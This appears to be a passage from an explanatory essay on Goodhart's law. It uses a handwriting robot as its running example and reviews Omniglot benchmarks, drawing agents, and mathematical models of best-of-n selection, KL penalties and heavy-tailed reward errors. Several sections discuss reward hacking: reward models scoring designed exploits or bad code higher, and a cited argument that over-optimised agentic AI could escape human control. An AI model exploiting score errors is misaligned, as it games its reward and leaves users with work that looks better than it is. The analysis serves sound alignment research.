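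These experiments show what can score well, which may be far worse than what training on the score would produce. The search started from noise or a blank image and could set each pixel freely. The image generators in the previous section could already draw, and training them on a recogniser's reward often improved their writing. A robot arm has even less freedom, because a pen makes continuous lines and can't easily produce static. But it could draw a vertical bar, which a digit classifier might accept as a 1.

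### Omniglot and the other four tasks

Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, with 20 people's drawings of each and a record of their pen strokes. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, published it in 2015 with five tasks, because a person who sees a new character once can do much more than recognise it. The tasks were to:

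- pick out another example of a character after seeing it once;
- draw new examples of it;
- work out the strokes that make it up;
- invent a character that fits a given alphabet;
- invent one freely.

The recognition task offers 20 characters from the same alphabet, so guessing gives an error rate of 95%. People got 4.5% wrong, and Lake and colleagues' system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), got 3.3% wrong.

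BPL stores each character as a short program that specifies the strokes, the smaller movements within them and where each stroke starts in relation to the others. It uses this program for several tasks. It recognises a character by checking how well the program explains each candidate image, and draws a new example by running the program again with slight variations in the movement.

For the other tasks, judges tried to tell BPL's work from people's, and guessing would get 50% correct. They scored 52% on new examples, 49% on characters for a given alphabet and 51% on free inventions. They scored 59% when they watched films of characters being drawn, so BPL's movements were a little easier to spot than its finished drawings.

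Other researchers mostly took up recognition, often in an easier form. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed the first three years of results. In the popular version of the task, the 20 choices come from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. Systems also train on more alphabets, and researchers rotate each character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to create more characters. The table gives error rates for several systems under the different conditions.

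| | Original task, 5 training alphabets | Original task, 30 training alphabets | Same alphabet, extra rotated characters | Different alphabets, extra rotated characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training characters | 146 | 964 | 3,856 | 4,800 |
| People | – | 4.5% | – | – |
| BPL | 4.2% | 3.3% | – | – |
| Simple network from 2015 | 23.2% | 13.5% | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 30.1% | 13.7% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
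| Variational homoencoder | – | 18.7% | – | 4.8% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The prototypical network, which learns by practising on thousands of small recognition problems, gets 4.0% wrong on the easier task. That looks slightly better than people's 4.5%. But on the original task it gets 13.7% wrong and is no better than the simple network from 2015. With only five training alphabets, which Lake and colleagues consider closer to a person's experience, it is worse than the simple network.

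Most of the difference between 13.7% and 4.0% seems to come from the training data. Adding rotated characters, while still choosing within one alphabet, reduces the error to 6.0%. The extra characters also allowed a harder training exercise, with 60 choices instead of 20. Switching to different alphabets and adding the last thousand or so characters accounts for the remaining two points.

These results don't come from gaming the score, since a person would agree with the network's correct matches. The attentive recurrent comparator even does better than people at choosing within one alphabet, though it needs rotated and distorted characters in its training data to do so. But neither network can draw a character it recognises, because its only output is a choice between images. Making that choice requires information about what distinguishes one character from another, but almost none about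 how someone would write them.

The recognition score therefore means different things for different systems. BPL, with an error rate of 3.3%, can also draw characters, because it recognises them by reconstructing how someone might have written them. The comparator has a lower error rate, 1.5%, but can't draw. BPL also had considerable help, since it learned from recorded pen strokes as well as images, and its designers built in the idea that characters consist of strokes. Lake and colleagues admit that such built-in assumptions are controversial.

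Lake and colleagues found that neural networks could draw convincing new examples of some characters, but other examples varied too much or too little. They doubted that these examples would fool judges, though no one had tested this. By 2019, no new system had attempted all five tasks together.

Two later accounts of Omniglot differ, but they can both be true if "Omniglot" refers to a different test in each. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reports that most published work was still on the easier task, and that deep networks had not reached human level on the original task without heavy use of artificial training examples. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) offered a replacement for Omniglot on the grounds that recent methods were almost perfect on it.

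Recent papers still use easier versions of the test. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) pools all 50 alphabets and splits the characters at random, so the system will usually have trained on other letters from a test character's alphabet. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024), a drawing study, also trains on letters from the test characters' alphabets, holding back only three characters from each. These are reasonable ways to compare methods, but they don't measure how well a system handles an unfamiliar alphabet.

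### Learning to draw with a simulated brush

The third line of research comes closest to Turry, because it gives a system a brush and rewards it for the picture it paints. *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning* (Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) describes SPIRAL, in which an agent sees a target character and tries to reproduce it in a painting program. At each step, the agent chooses where the next curve ends, how it bends, and the size and pressure of the brush.

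The researchers compared a reward based on pixel distance from the target with one from a *discriminator*, a second network that trains alongside the agent and learns to tell the agent's drawings from real images. With only the pixel reward, agents failed to learn reasonable copies of MNIST digits, and the researchers couldn't make that reward work well at all on Omniglot characters. Agents trained with the discriminator's reward copied both accurately.

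Agents trained on the discriminator's reward reached a lower pixel distance than agents trained to reduce pixel distance. The pixel-trained agents drew badly and also scored badly on the proxy, so this is not a Goodhart effect.

Both rewards are highest for an exact copy, so they must differ in how they guide an agent towards one. Pixel error penalises a misplaced thin stroke more than a blank page, as in the earlier two-column example. The penalty is the same whether the stroke misses by one column or by thirty, so the agent gets no reward for moving closer until its stroke begins to overlap the target. Ganin and colleagues point out that many images are equally far from a target in pixels even though some are much more like it in meaning. A discriminator can rank those images differently and so give the agent useful guidance.

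A discriminator can also end up only comparing pixels. In the original method, it receives the target paired with either a drawing or a second copy of the target. Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*, point out that it could always tell these pairs apart by checking whether the two images are identical, which would make it a poor guide. They instead show it half of the target with the opposite half of either the drawing or the target, so it has to judge whether the halves belong together.

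Mellor and colleagues trained agents to copy Omniglot characters. Without any penalty for the number or length of strokes, the agents achieved "almost perfect reconstructions but with un-natural movements". The score correctly rated the finished pictures but did not measure the movements that produced them. The researchers added the penalties and set their size by trial and error, looking at the results, so human judgement supplied what the reward had left out.

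Whether the movements matter depends on the goal. Robotica's customers see only the finished card, so an arm that traced every letter from end to start could satisfy them. Odd movements would be a problem if they made the arm slow or worked only for characters it had practised. Researchers who care about movement now measure it directly. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people rated how human-like a robot's movements were as it wrote letters. The average was 71.5 out of 100, ranging from 57 for "F" to 84 for "o". In *Grip, Trace, Write* (2026), a robotic hand learns to write by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The second stage improved its precision, pen force and speed, and helped it complete more of the writing. These gains extended to English and Chinese text it had not practised.

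More recent work suggests that SPIRAL's pixel reward failed partly because the agent started with no ability to draw. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to copy pictures by writing drawing code, using a reward that combined pixel distance with other measures. The average squared error was 23.1 for the original model, 14.2 after reinforcement learning alone, 8.6 after learning from examples alone, and 4.4 after learning from examples followed by reinforcement learning. Of the rewards they compared, those based only on pixels gave the closest copies but did worse on a measure of whether the content matched.

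An unimpressive drawing can get a respectable similarity score. In *Paint What You See*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 25 general-purpose models copy pictures with brush strokes. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.535 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a canvas filled with the picture's average colour scored 0.534. Only a fifth of the score depends on matching edges, so a plain canvas can in principle earn up to 0.8. Gemini did capture a few edges, and a specialised painting program scored 0.665 with a similar allowance of strokes, so higher scores do reflect better copying. But an agent trained on this score from scratch could raise its score quickly by learning to paint rectangles.

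### Did narrow benchmarks drive progress anyway?

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably reply that a test doesn't have to cover a whole skill to be useful. Lake and colleagues themselves credit large datasets such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with helping to revive neural networks. They also count new methods of learning from related tasks, many of them tested on Omniglot, among the most exciting advances of the period. Networks have made real progress on a task that had been difficult for them. Within one alphabet, the error rate of the best network with extra training data fell from 8.0% in 2015 to 1.5%.

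Omniglot also remains useful for questions that have little to do with writing. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) uses it to test whether a mechanism that a network learned on artificial data carries over to other data, and *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026) uses it to measure similarities between scripts. Omniglot's partial coverage of the skill doesn't matter in these studies because the researchers are interested only in the part they measure.

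The reply is weaker as a defence of claims about skill. Progress was greatest on the task with a convenient error rate, and Lake and colleagues found less on the other four. We can't tell from this history whether a broader test would have produced better methods or only discouraged people from working on the problem. But a narrow test can hide a gap in skill. A reader who saw only the prototypical network's 4.0% error rate would have concluded that machines had caught up with people, although the same network made three times as many errors as people on the original task.

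Systems have made progress on the missing abilities since 2019; HandwritingAgent, for example, imitates handwriting stroke by stroke. Its scores don't measure how well it would do on Omniglot's five tasks, but the materials to test this already exist. Lake and colleagues released the pen strokes in a more convenient format with their progress report, and recommended two training sets of only five alphabets each.

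## When does stricter selection on a score help, stall or harm?

Training on a text recogniser's reward gave one image generator much better lettering, while a search for high scores from a digit classifier produced static. A small mathematical model can reproduce both outcomes, and also a case in which the score keeps rising while the target stays put. It treats each note's score as its quality plus an error:

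$$M = G + \xi$$

The error ξ (xi) is positive when a note scores higher than it deserves. Optimisation here means that Robotica writes many notes and keeps either every note that scores above a threshold *m* or the highest-scoring of *n* notes.

The main papers on this model use different notation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the notation above. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives *G* = *M* + ξ in one sentence, which would reverse the sign of the error, but its results use *M* = *G* + ξ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses *U* = *V* + *X*, where *U* is the score, *V* is the true utility and *X* is the error. Below, a positive error always means an overrated note.

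### Bell-curve errors

Suppose that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A note scores 4. Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way, so their expected values must be equal. They must also add up to 4, so the note's expected quality is 2. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\frac{m}{2}$$

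If the two spreads differ, the fraction becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2}\,m$$

If the error has four times the variance of quality, on average only a fifth of a high score's excess over the mean reflects quality. This fraction is always positive, so a stricter threshold always raises expected quality, though by less than it raises the average score. This is the regressional effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy.

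The correlation between score and quality still falls as selection gets stricter, because the selected notes hardly differ in score. With equal variances, it is 0.71 across all notes, about 0.30 in the top 1% by score and 0.25 in the top 0.1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it goes to zero, but extremely slowly.

For best-of-*n* selection, let *e<sub>n</sub>* be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages √2 *e<sub>n</sub>* and the winner's quality averages half of that, or *e<sub>n</sub>*/√2. With 10 notes, *e<sub>n</sub>* is 1.54 and the winner's expected quality is 1.09. The expected quality rises to 1.77 with 100 notes and 2.29 with 1,000, so each tenfold increase in the number of notes adds less than the one before.

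### One smear in a thousand

Now give the camera a rare fault. One note in 1,000 is a smear that always scores 10 and has a true quality of −3, while the other notes are as before. An ordinary note reaches a score of 10 less than once in a trillion attempts, so a smear wins whenever the batch contains one. The chance that a batch of *n* contains no smear is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G\text{ of chosen note}]=0.999^n\,\frac{e_n}{\sqrt2}+(1-0.999^n)(-3)$$

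For 100 notes, the chance that none has a smear is 0.905, and the expected quality is 0.905 × 1.77 − 0.095 × 3, or 1.32.

| Notes written | Chance of a smear | Expected quality if there is no smear | Expected quality overall | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 1.05 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.32 | 4.16 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.29 | −1.05 | 8.01 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | −3.00 | 10.00 |

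The score keeps rising as Robotica writes more notes, but expected quality peaks at about 1.37 when it writes around 60. Beyond about 540 notes, Robotica would do better to post one at random than to choose by score.

Ordinary checks would probably miss the fault. The smears lower the overall correlation between score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.67, and a random sample of 50 notes has a 95% chance of containing none. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general bound on the effect of such rare faults. If a fault affects only the top fraction δ of scores, and quality has a limited range, the fault can change the expected quality of the best of *n* by at most *n*δ times that range. A fault in the top thousandth therefore does little until *n* reaches the dozens or hundreds. They also show that best-of-*n* selection depends only on how the scores rank the outputs,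 so a smear that scored 10,000 would do no more damage than one that scored 10.

### How quickly large errors become rare

The smear example is set up so that stricter selection does harm, because the camera makes its largest error on one of the worst notes. When errors are unrelated to quality, the effect of stricter selection depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose that notes are either bad (quality 0) or good (quality 1), in equal numbers. A note with score *s* is either a good note with an error of *s* − 1 or a bad note with an error of *s*. Writing *p* for the density of the errors, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is good:

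$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid s)}{P(\text{bad}\mid s)}=\frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}$$

For a standard bell curve, this ratio is *e*<sup>*s* − 1/2</sup>, which grows rapidly with the score. For a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by the same factor with every extra unit, it is always *e*, about 2.72. If the density of large errors follows a power law such as 1/*x*<sup>4</sup>, the ratio is (*s*/(*s* − 1))<sup>4</sup>, which shrinks towards 1 as the score rises.

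| Score | Chance the note is good, bell-curve errors | Laplace errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Under a power law, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost uninformative about the note, even though a score of 3 is quite informative. Raising the threshold from 3 to 100 would therefore lose most of the benefit of selection.

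Gui and colleagues prove the general result for errors that are independent of quality, when quality has an upper and a lower limit. With bell-curve errors, the expected quality of the highest-scoring of *n* notes approaches the maximum as *n* grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off between the average and the maximum. With *heavy-tailed* errors, it returns to the average of unselected notes. A distribution has a heavy tail, as power laws do, if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows.

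El-Mhamdi and Hoang also assume independence, but they keep the top fraction α of outputs and study the correlation between score and quality within that group. When quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, the correlation becomes negative, because errors above a high threshold tend to overshoot it by an amount proportional to the threshold. With the 1/*x*<sup>4</sup> density, errors above *x* average 1.5*x*. To score at least 10, a note of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10, so the notes of that quality that pass have an average score of 15. A note of quality 1 needs an error of only 9, so those that pass average 1 + 13.5, or 14.5, a lower score despite their higher quality.

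One estimate of how strict selection can safely be assumes evenly spread quality and power-law errors. Under those assumptions, if score and quality have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49% may be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on the error distribution as well as the correlation. With bell-curve errors and the same correlation of 0.9, stricter selection would keep helping indefinitely.

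When quality has no upper limit, its tail matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if quality and error both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers approaches 1. An extreme score is then most likely to come from an extraordinarily good output. If quality and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, quality still accounts for half of the score on average, by the symmetry argument. But according to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into Kwa and colleagues' paper, a very high score on a single note comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, with even odds.

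If a score's errors are independent of quality, selecting on it cannot lower the expected quality of notes below the unselected average, however heavy the errors' tail. A better note is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass a given threshold, so selection can waste effort but cannot favour bad notes. A reader of the blog post objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up with the starting quality "isn't very bad". The post's authors replied that they meant "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network's loss of an old ability. They added that a trained model no better aligned than its base model is a bad outcome for a developer.

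### Errors that depend on quality

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. Let *a* be the variance of quality, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is negative if better notes tend to get lower errors. For bell curves that vary jointly, and with *a* greater than *b*, they show that under strict selection

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

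When the variances are equal, the formula gives a half for any covariance, unless quality and error cancel exactly. If *a* exceeds *b*, the fraction is always positive. Otherwise it can be negative. For example, when *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so quality falls by a quarter of a point for every extra point of score. But that score is negatively correlated with quality from the start, and anyone who compared a few dozen notes would probably notice.

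They also define four outcomes of ever stricter selection.

| Outcome | Correlation among selected outputs | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

Bell-curve errors are the benign case. The 2024 and 2025 papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for a negative correlation among the top scorers, so evenly spread quality with independent power-law errors is strong in the 2024 paper and weak in the 2025 one, although the mathematics is the same. The newer definitions also classify the smears oddly. Expected quality falls to −3, worse than 99.8% of notes, but the outcome counts as weak because a bell curve has no minimum. For someone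 deciding how many notes to write, comparing the result with the average unselected note is more useful.

When errors depend on quality, a lighter-tailed error can do more harm than a heavier-tailed one. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which quality is never negative and the largest errors fall mainly on outputs with quality near zero. As the threshold *m* rises, expected quality shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where *b* now stands for the steepness of the error's power law. Doubling the threshold divides expected quality by four if *b* is 3 and by eight if *b* is 4, and the larger *b* means a lighter tail. In a more extreme example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet expected quality falls without limit as selection gets stricter, because the worst outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors.

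Even bell-curve errors can be a problem for strict selection if their spread varies. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, adapted here to handwriting, quality follows a standard bell curve. The camera's error has a standard deviation of 2 for middling notes, those with quality between −1 and 1, and the camera scores every other note perfectly. This camera is more accurate than one that is equally noisy about every note, but it is much worse for strict selection. A superb note needs a quality of at least 6 to score 6 or more, and only about one note in a billion is that good, whereas about one or two middling notes in a thousand reach that score through error. Kwa and colleagues say that expected quality tends to 0 as the required score rises. The limit should be 1, because the best of the middling notes are still the most likely of them to reach a high score, as Gui and colleagues' theorem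 implies. Their conclusion that this camera is worse for strict selection still holds, since expected quality would rise without limit with the equally noisy camera.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ<sub>c</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub>, and those of wrong answers one with μ<sub>w</sub> and σ<sub>w</sub>. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, best-of-*n* selection helps at first and harms later. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly *n*\* answers, where

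$$\ln n^{*}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

With means one unit apart and spreads that differ by 0.5, *n*\* is about 7. If the spreads differ by 0.25, *n*\* is almost 3,000. A small error in measuring the spreads would therefore greatly change the recommended number of answers.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Best-of-*n* selection leaves the writing system unchanged, whereas training with a KL penalty of size β changes how often the system produces each kind of note. Ideally, the training multiplies each note's original probability by *e*<sup>*M*/β</sup> and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

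In the smear example, with a penalty of β = 3, the share of smears rises from 0.1% to 2.4% and average quality rises from about 0 to 0.25. With β = 2, smears make up 10% of the output and average quality is 0.14. With β = 1, they make up 89% and average quality is −2.56. A strong enough penalty works, but as it is weakened there is little warning before it fails.

The size of the smear's score matters here, unlike in best-of-*n* selection. If Robotica capped all scores at 5, a score that ordinary notes reach only about once in 5,000 attempts, the share of smears at β = 1 would drop from 89% to about 5%.

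Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores have a heavy tail with no cap, a system can obtain an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL cost. Their method is to take very rare outputs with enormous scores and make them slightly less rare. Raising the probability of a group of outputs from *q* to a much larger but still small *p* costs about

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx p\ln\frac{p}{q}-p$$

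Suppose the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*<sup>3</sup>. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion notes and average 1,500. Training that makes them 1% of the output adds about 15 to the average score, with a divergence of 0.15. Scores above a million occur once in 10<sup>18</sup> notes. Training that makes them one note in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003. The further up the tail the system goes, the less divergence it needs for the same gain. This does not happen with a standard bell curve, where making scores above 1,000 account for 1% of the output would require a divergence of about 5,000.

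In the scheme with the smaller KL divergence, 99,999 notes in 100,000 are written as before. If quality has a light tail, its average must then stay close to where it started, even though the score can rise without limit. The proof does not require errors to be independent of quality. But when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit.

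The heavy-tailed result shows that such a system exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training process, and they think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow, possibly along with quality. They expect trouble especially when developers hold the divergence fixed. In a rough model, once the average score is large, a system gains more by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting ordinary quality fall than by maintaining it.

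A different penalty can remove the advantage of moving further up the tail. In the discussion below *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a comment cites a proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses chi-squared divergence, which for a rare group of outputs is roughly *p*<sup>2</sup>/*q*. In the power-law example, the penalty would be about 100,000 for the 1% scheme and about 100 million for the one-in-100,000 scheme, so it increases further up the tail. The comment warns that this is restrictive in practice, because a system that cannot make any output vastly more likely than before can improve only if its starting model was already capable.

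### The tails of real reward models

Whether these results matter depends on the errors of real reward models, which nobody can observe directly without knowing the true quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore looked at scores, reasoning that light-tailed scores usually imply light-tailed errors. They tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings, and the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

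However, heavy optimisation is often unsafe, which we would not expect if errors were light-tailed and independent. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), optimising too hard against a reward model eventually lowered the score from a separate "gold" model that stood in for people. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. More recent tests reported in *HARVE* (2026) fit that explanation. Eight open reward models each compared good answers with answers designed to exploit the models. They scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but for one kind of exploit, hedge stripping, one model did so in only 21%. Independent noise would not make a model repeatedly score the same kind of bad answer higher.

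Gui and colleagues have the most direct measurements because their tasks had checkable answers. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth by score were no worse than average. The six exceptions were all on one set of Python programming problems. One of these reward models worked best with *n* = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by *n* = 32. For three others, any selection was worse than none, and the largest losses were 17.1 points for InternLM2-7B and 16.5 for Starling-7B.

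Starling-7B is probably the model that Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed on ordinary chat. If so, light-tailed scores on chat did not keep high scores from going to bad code. Gui and colleagues also tested whether the spread of the top scores could predict where a limit on *n* would help, but it predicted this worse than chance. The correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted it very well. So did the reward model's accuracy in ranking answers, which suggests that these particular failures were not confined to the far tail.

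That is a reason to be cautious about methods that use only scores. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail of the scores for each prompt and select more cautiously when it is heavy. They report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, they first rescale scores to between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1. This is almost the reverse of the rare, enormous scores in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, so evidence about one kind of tail does not apply to the other.

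Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had the larger variance, which is the condition under which stricter selection eventually does harm. They suggest that reward hacking may be frequent in practice. Their findings are compatible with the rarity of failures in Gui and colleagues' data, because a set of 32 answers would not show a turning point at several hundred or several thousand. Gui and colleagues warn that no finite set of answers can show that a larger *n* is safe.

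In other experiments the bell-curve model works well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger one. They found that optimisation behaved like choosing among independent bell-curve draws with imperfect information. In their theory, the gain in quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pC)\}}$$

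where σ is the spread of quality, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *C* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation cannot raise this limit without more comparisons, and those help slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The larger model stood in for human judges, however, so the experiments could not detect mistakes that it shared with the smaller ones.

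### Should there be a limit on optimisation?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the tail theorems to argue for a "principled limit" on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that human preferences are too vague and dependent on context to write down exactly, so any training objective will differ from what the developers want, and training won't satisfy even that objective perfectly. Avoiding a strong Goodhart effect requires the resulting discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal. They consider this unlikely, because the discrepancy can grow in many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Since nobody can tell in advance where the strong effect will begin, they recommend that developers stop early or restrict the capacity of their models. For AI systems that act as agents, they warn, passing that point could lead to an irreversible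 loss of human control.

The benign cases undermine the claim that the discrepancy must have a thinner tail than quality for selection to help. If quality has a maximum, it has no tail, yet selection still approaches that maximum when errors are independent and follow a bell curve. For quality without a maximum, Kwa and colleagues prove that expected quality rises without limit as long as errors are independent and their tail is sufficiently light, even if quality has a lighter tail still. With independent heavy-tailed errors, quality falls back to average but no lower. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of distributions, but they still describe the strong case as a "plausible default".

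Dependence between errors and quality is a better argument for their position. The smears, the camera that was noisy only on middling notes and the reward models that scored bad code higher all had errors that varied with quality, and the benign theorems don't rule out harm in such cases. But nobody has shown that such dependence usually leads to severe harm. In Gui and colleagues' data, most combinations of task and reward model showed no failure up to *n* = 32, though this is weak optimisation compared with training a large model.

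For some tasks, people can find the breaking point in advance, contrary to the claim that nobody can. They can often judge outputs even when they cannot write down a formula for quality. Robotica could have readers grade the highest-scoring notes from batches of 10, 100 and 1,000, and would discover the smears without knowing the distribution of errors. This works less well if the outputs are too complex for people to judge, or if one bad output could cause serious damage. A limit then makes sense as a precaution, but the theorems do not determine where to set it. For the smears, a limit of 60 notes would be nearly ideal and a limit of 1,000 would be worse than no selection.

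## Why can training improve the target first and damage it later?

A score with no random errors and no rare faults can still improve a system's work for a while and then damage it. All this requires is a limit on what the system can do. Suppose that each of Robotica's notes has an amount of resemblance to the samples, *x*, and an amount of legibility, *y*. Neither can be negative, and because both use up the arm's limited time, they add up to at most 3. The proxy gives more weight to resemblance and the target gives more weight to legibility:

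$$M = 2x + y \qquad\qquad G = x + 2y$$

Training starts from a blank card at (0, 0) and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, gaining two units of resemblance for every unit of legibility. At (2, 1) the arm is using all its available time. From then on it can gain resemblance only by giving up an equal amount of legibility, and since the proxy counts resemblance double, training makes that trade until no legibility is left.

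| | Resemblance | Legibility | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| End of training | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Best note for the target | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The proxy rises throughout training, while the target rises to 4 and then falls to 3. An engineer who checked the proxy beforehand would probably have approved it, because its correlation with the target is 0.5 across notes spread evenly over the triangle of possibilities. But the correlation is −1 among notes that use all the available time, and training ends up producing notes of that kind.

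### From one note to a whole policy

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that reinforcement learning has the same geometry. A *policy* is a system's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. They describe a policy by how often it takes action *a* in state *s*:

$$\eta(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

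The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later steps count for less. The policy's expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies:

$$J=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,\eta(s,a)$$

For a writing arm, one state might be the end of an "o", and the actions might be joining it to the next letter or lifting the pen. If a join earns 2 points and its discounted frequency is 30, joins contribute 60 points. The weights *R* have the same function as the 2 and the 1 in the formula for *M*.

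The frequencies also have limits, because an arm that joins more often must lift less often. The achievable combinations form a shape with flat sides and sharp corners, like the triangle but usually in many more dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

A program that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest crosses this shape in a straight line until it hits a side. It then follows the side in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest, and turns again at the next side. If the proxy and the target point less than 90° apart, the first leg from inside the shape raises both, but any later turn may lead in a direction that lowers the target. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks with each leg, so the path turns further from the proxy's direction each time, which is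 why the danger grows with optimisation pressure.

The danger is smaller when the proxy and target point in similar directions. In the note example, they are 36.9° apart. If the target, like the proxy, had given more weight to resemblance than to legibility, it would have been within 18.4° of the proxy on that side and would have kept rising along the edge.

To see how common the effect is, the researchers tested small artificial worlds. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some with a cliff along the bottom edge that the agent could slip over. Others were branching trees or had up to 512 states with random connections. In each world, the researchers drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the target, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They calculated the policy for each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation pressure.

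Karwowski and colleagues found that the target fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. They call the effect "pervasive" in a heading but "common (albeit not universal)" in the text. The percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards and includes drops of any size, so it doesn't estimate how often the effect occurs in real products. They computed each policy directly, without a neural network, and only expect ordinary training to follow a roughly similar path.

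### A rule for stopping at the bend

If engineers know roughly how far apart the proxy and the target can be, they can stop before the target falls. Let θ be the largest angle they consider possible. The rule is to stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\,\lVert R\rVert$$

where ‖*R*‖ is the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own favourite direction. In the note example ‖*R*‖ is √5, or 2.24. With θ at 36.9°, the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24, or 1.34. The first leg earns 2.24 per unit of distance and the slide along the edge would earn only 0.71, so the rule stops training at (2, 1), where the target is 4.

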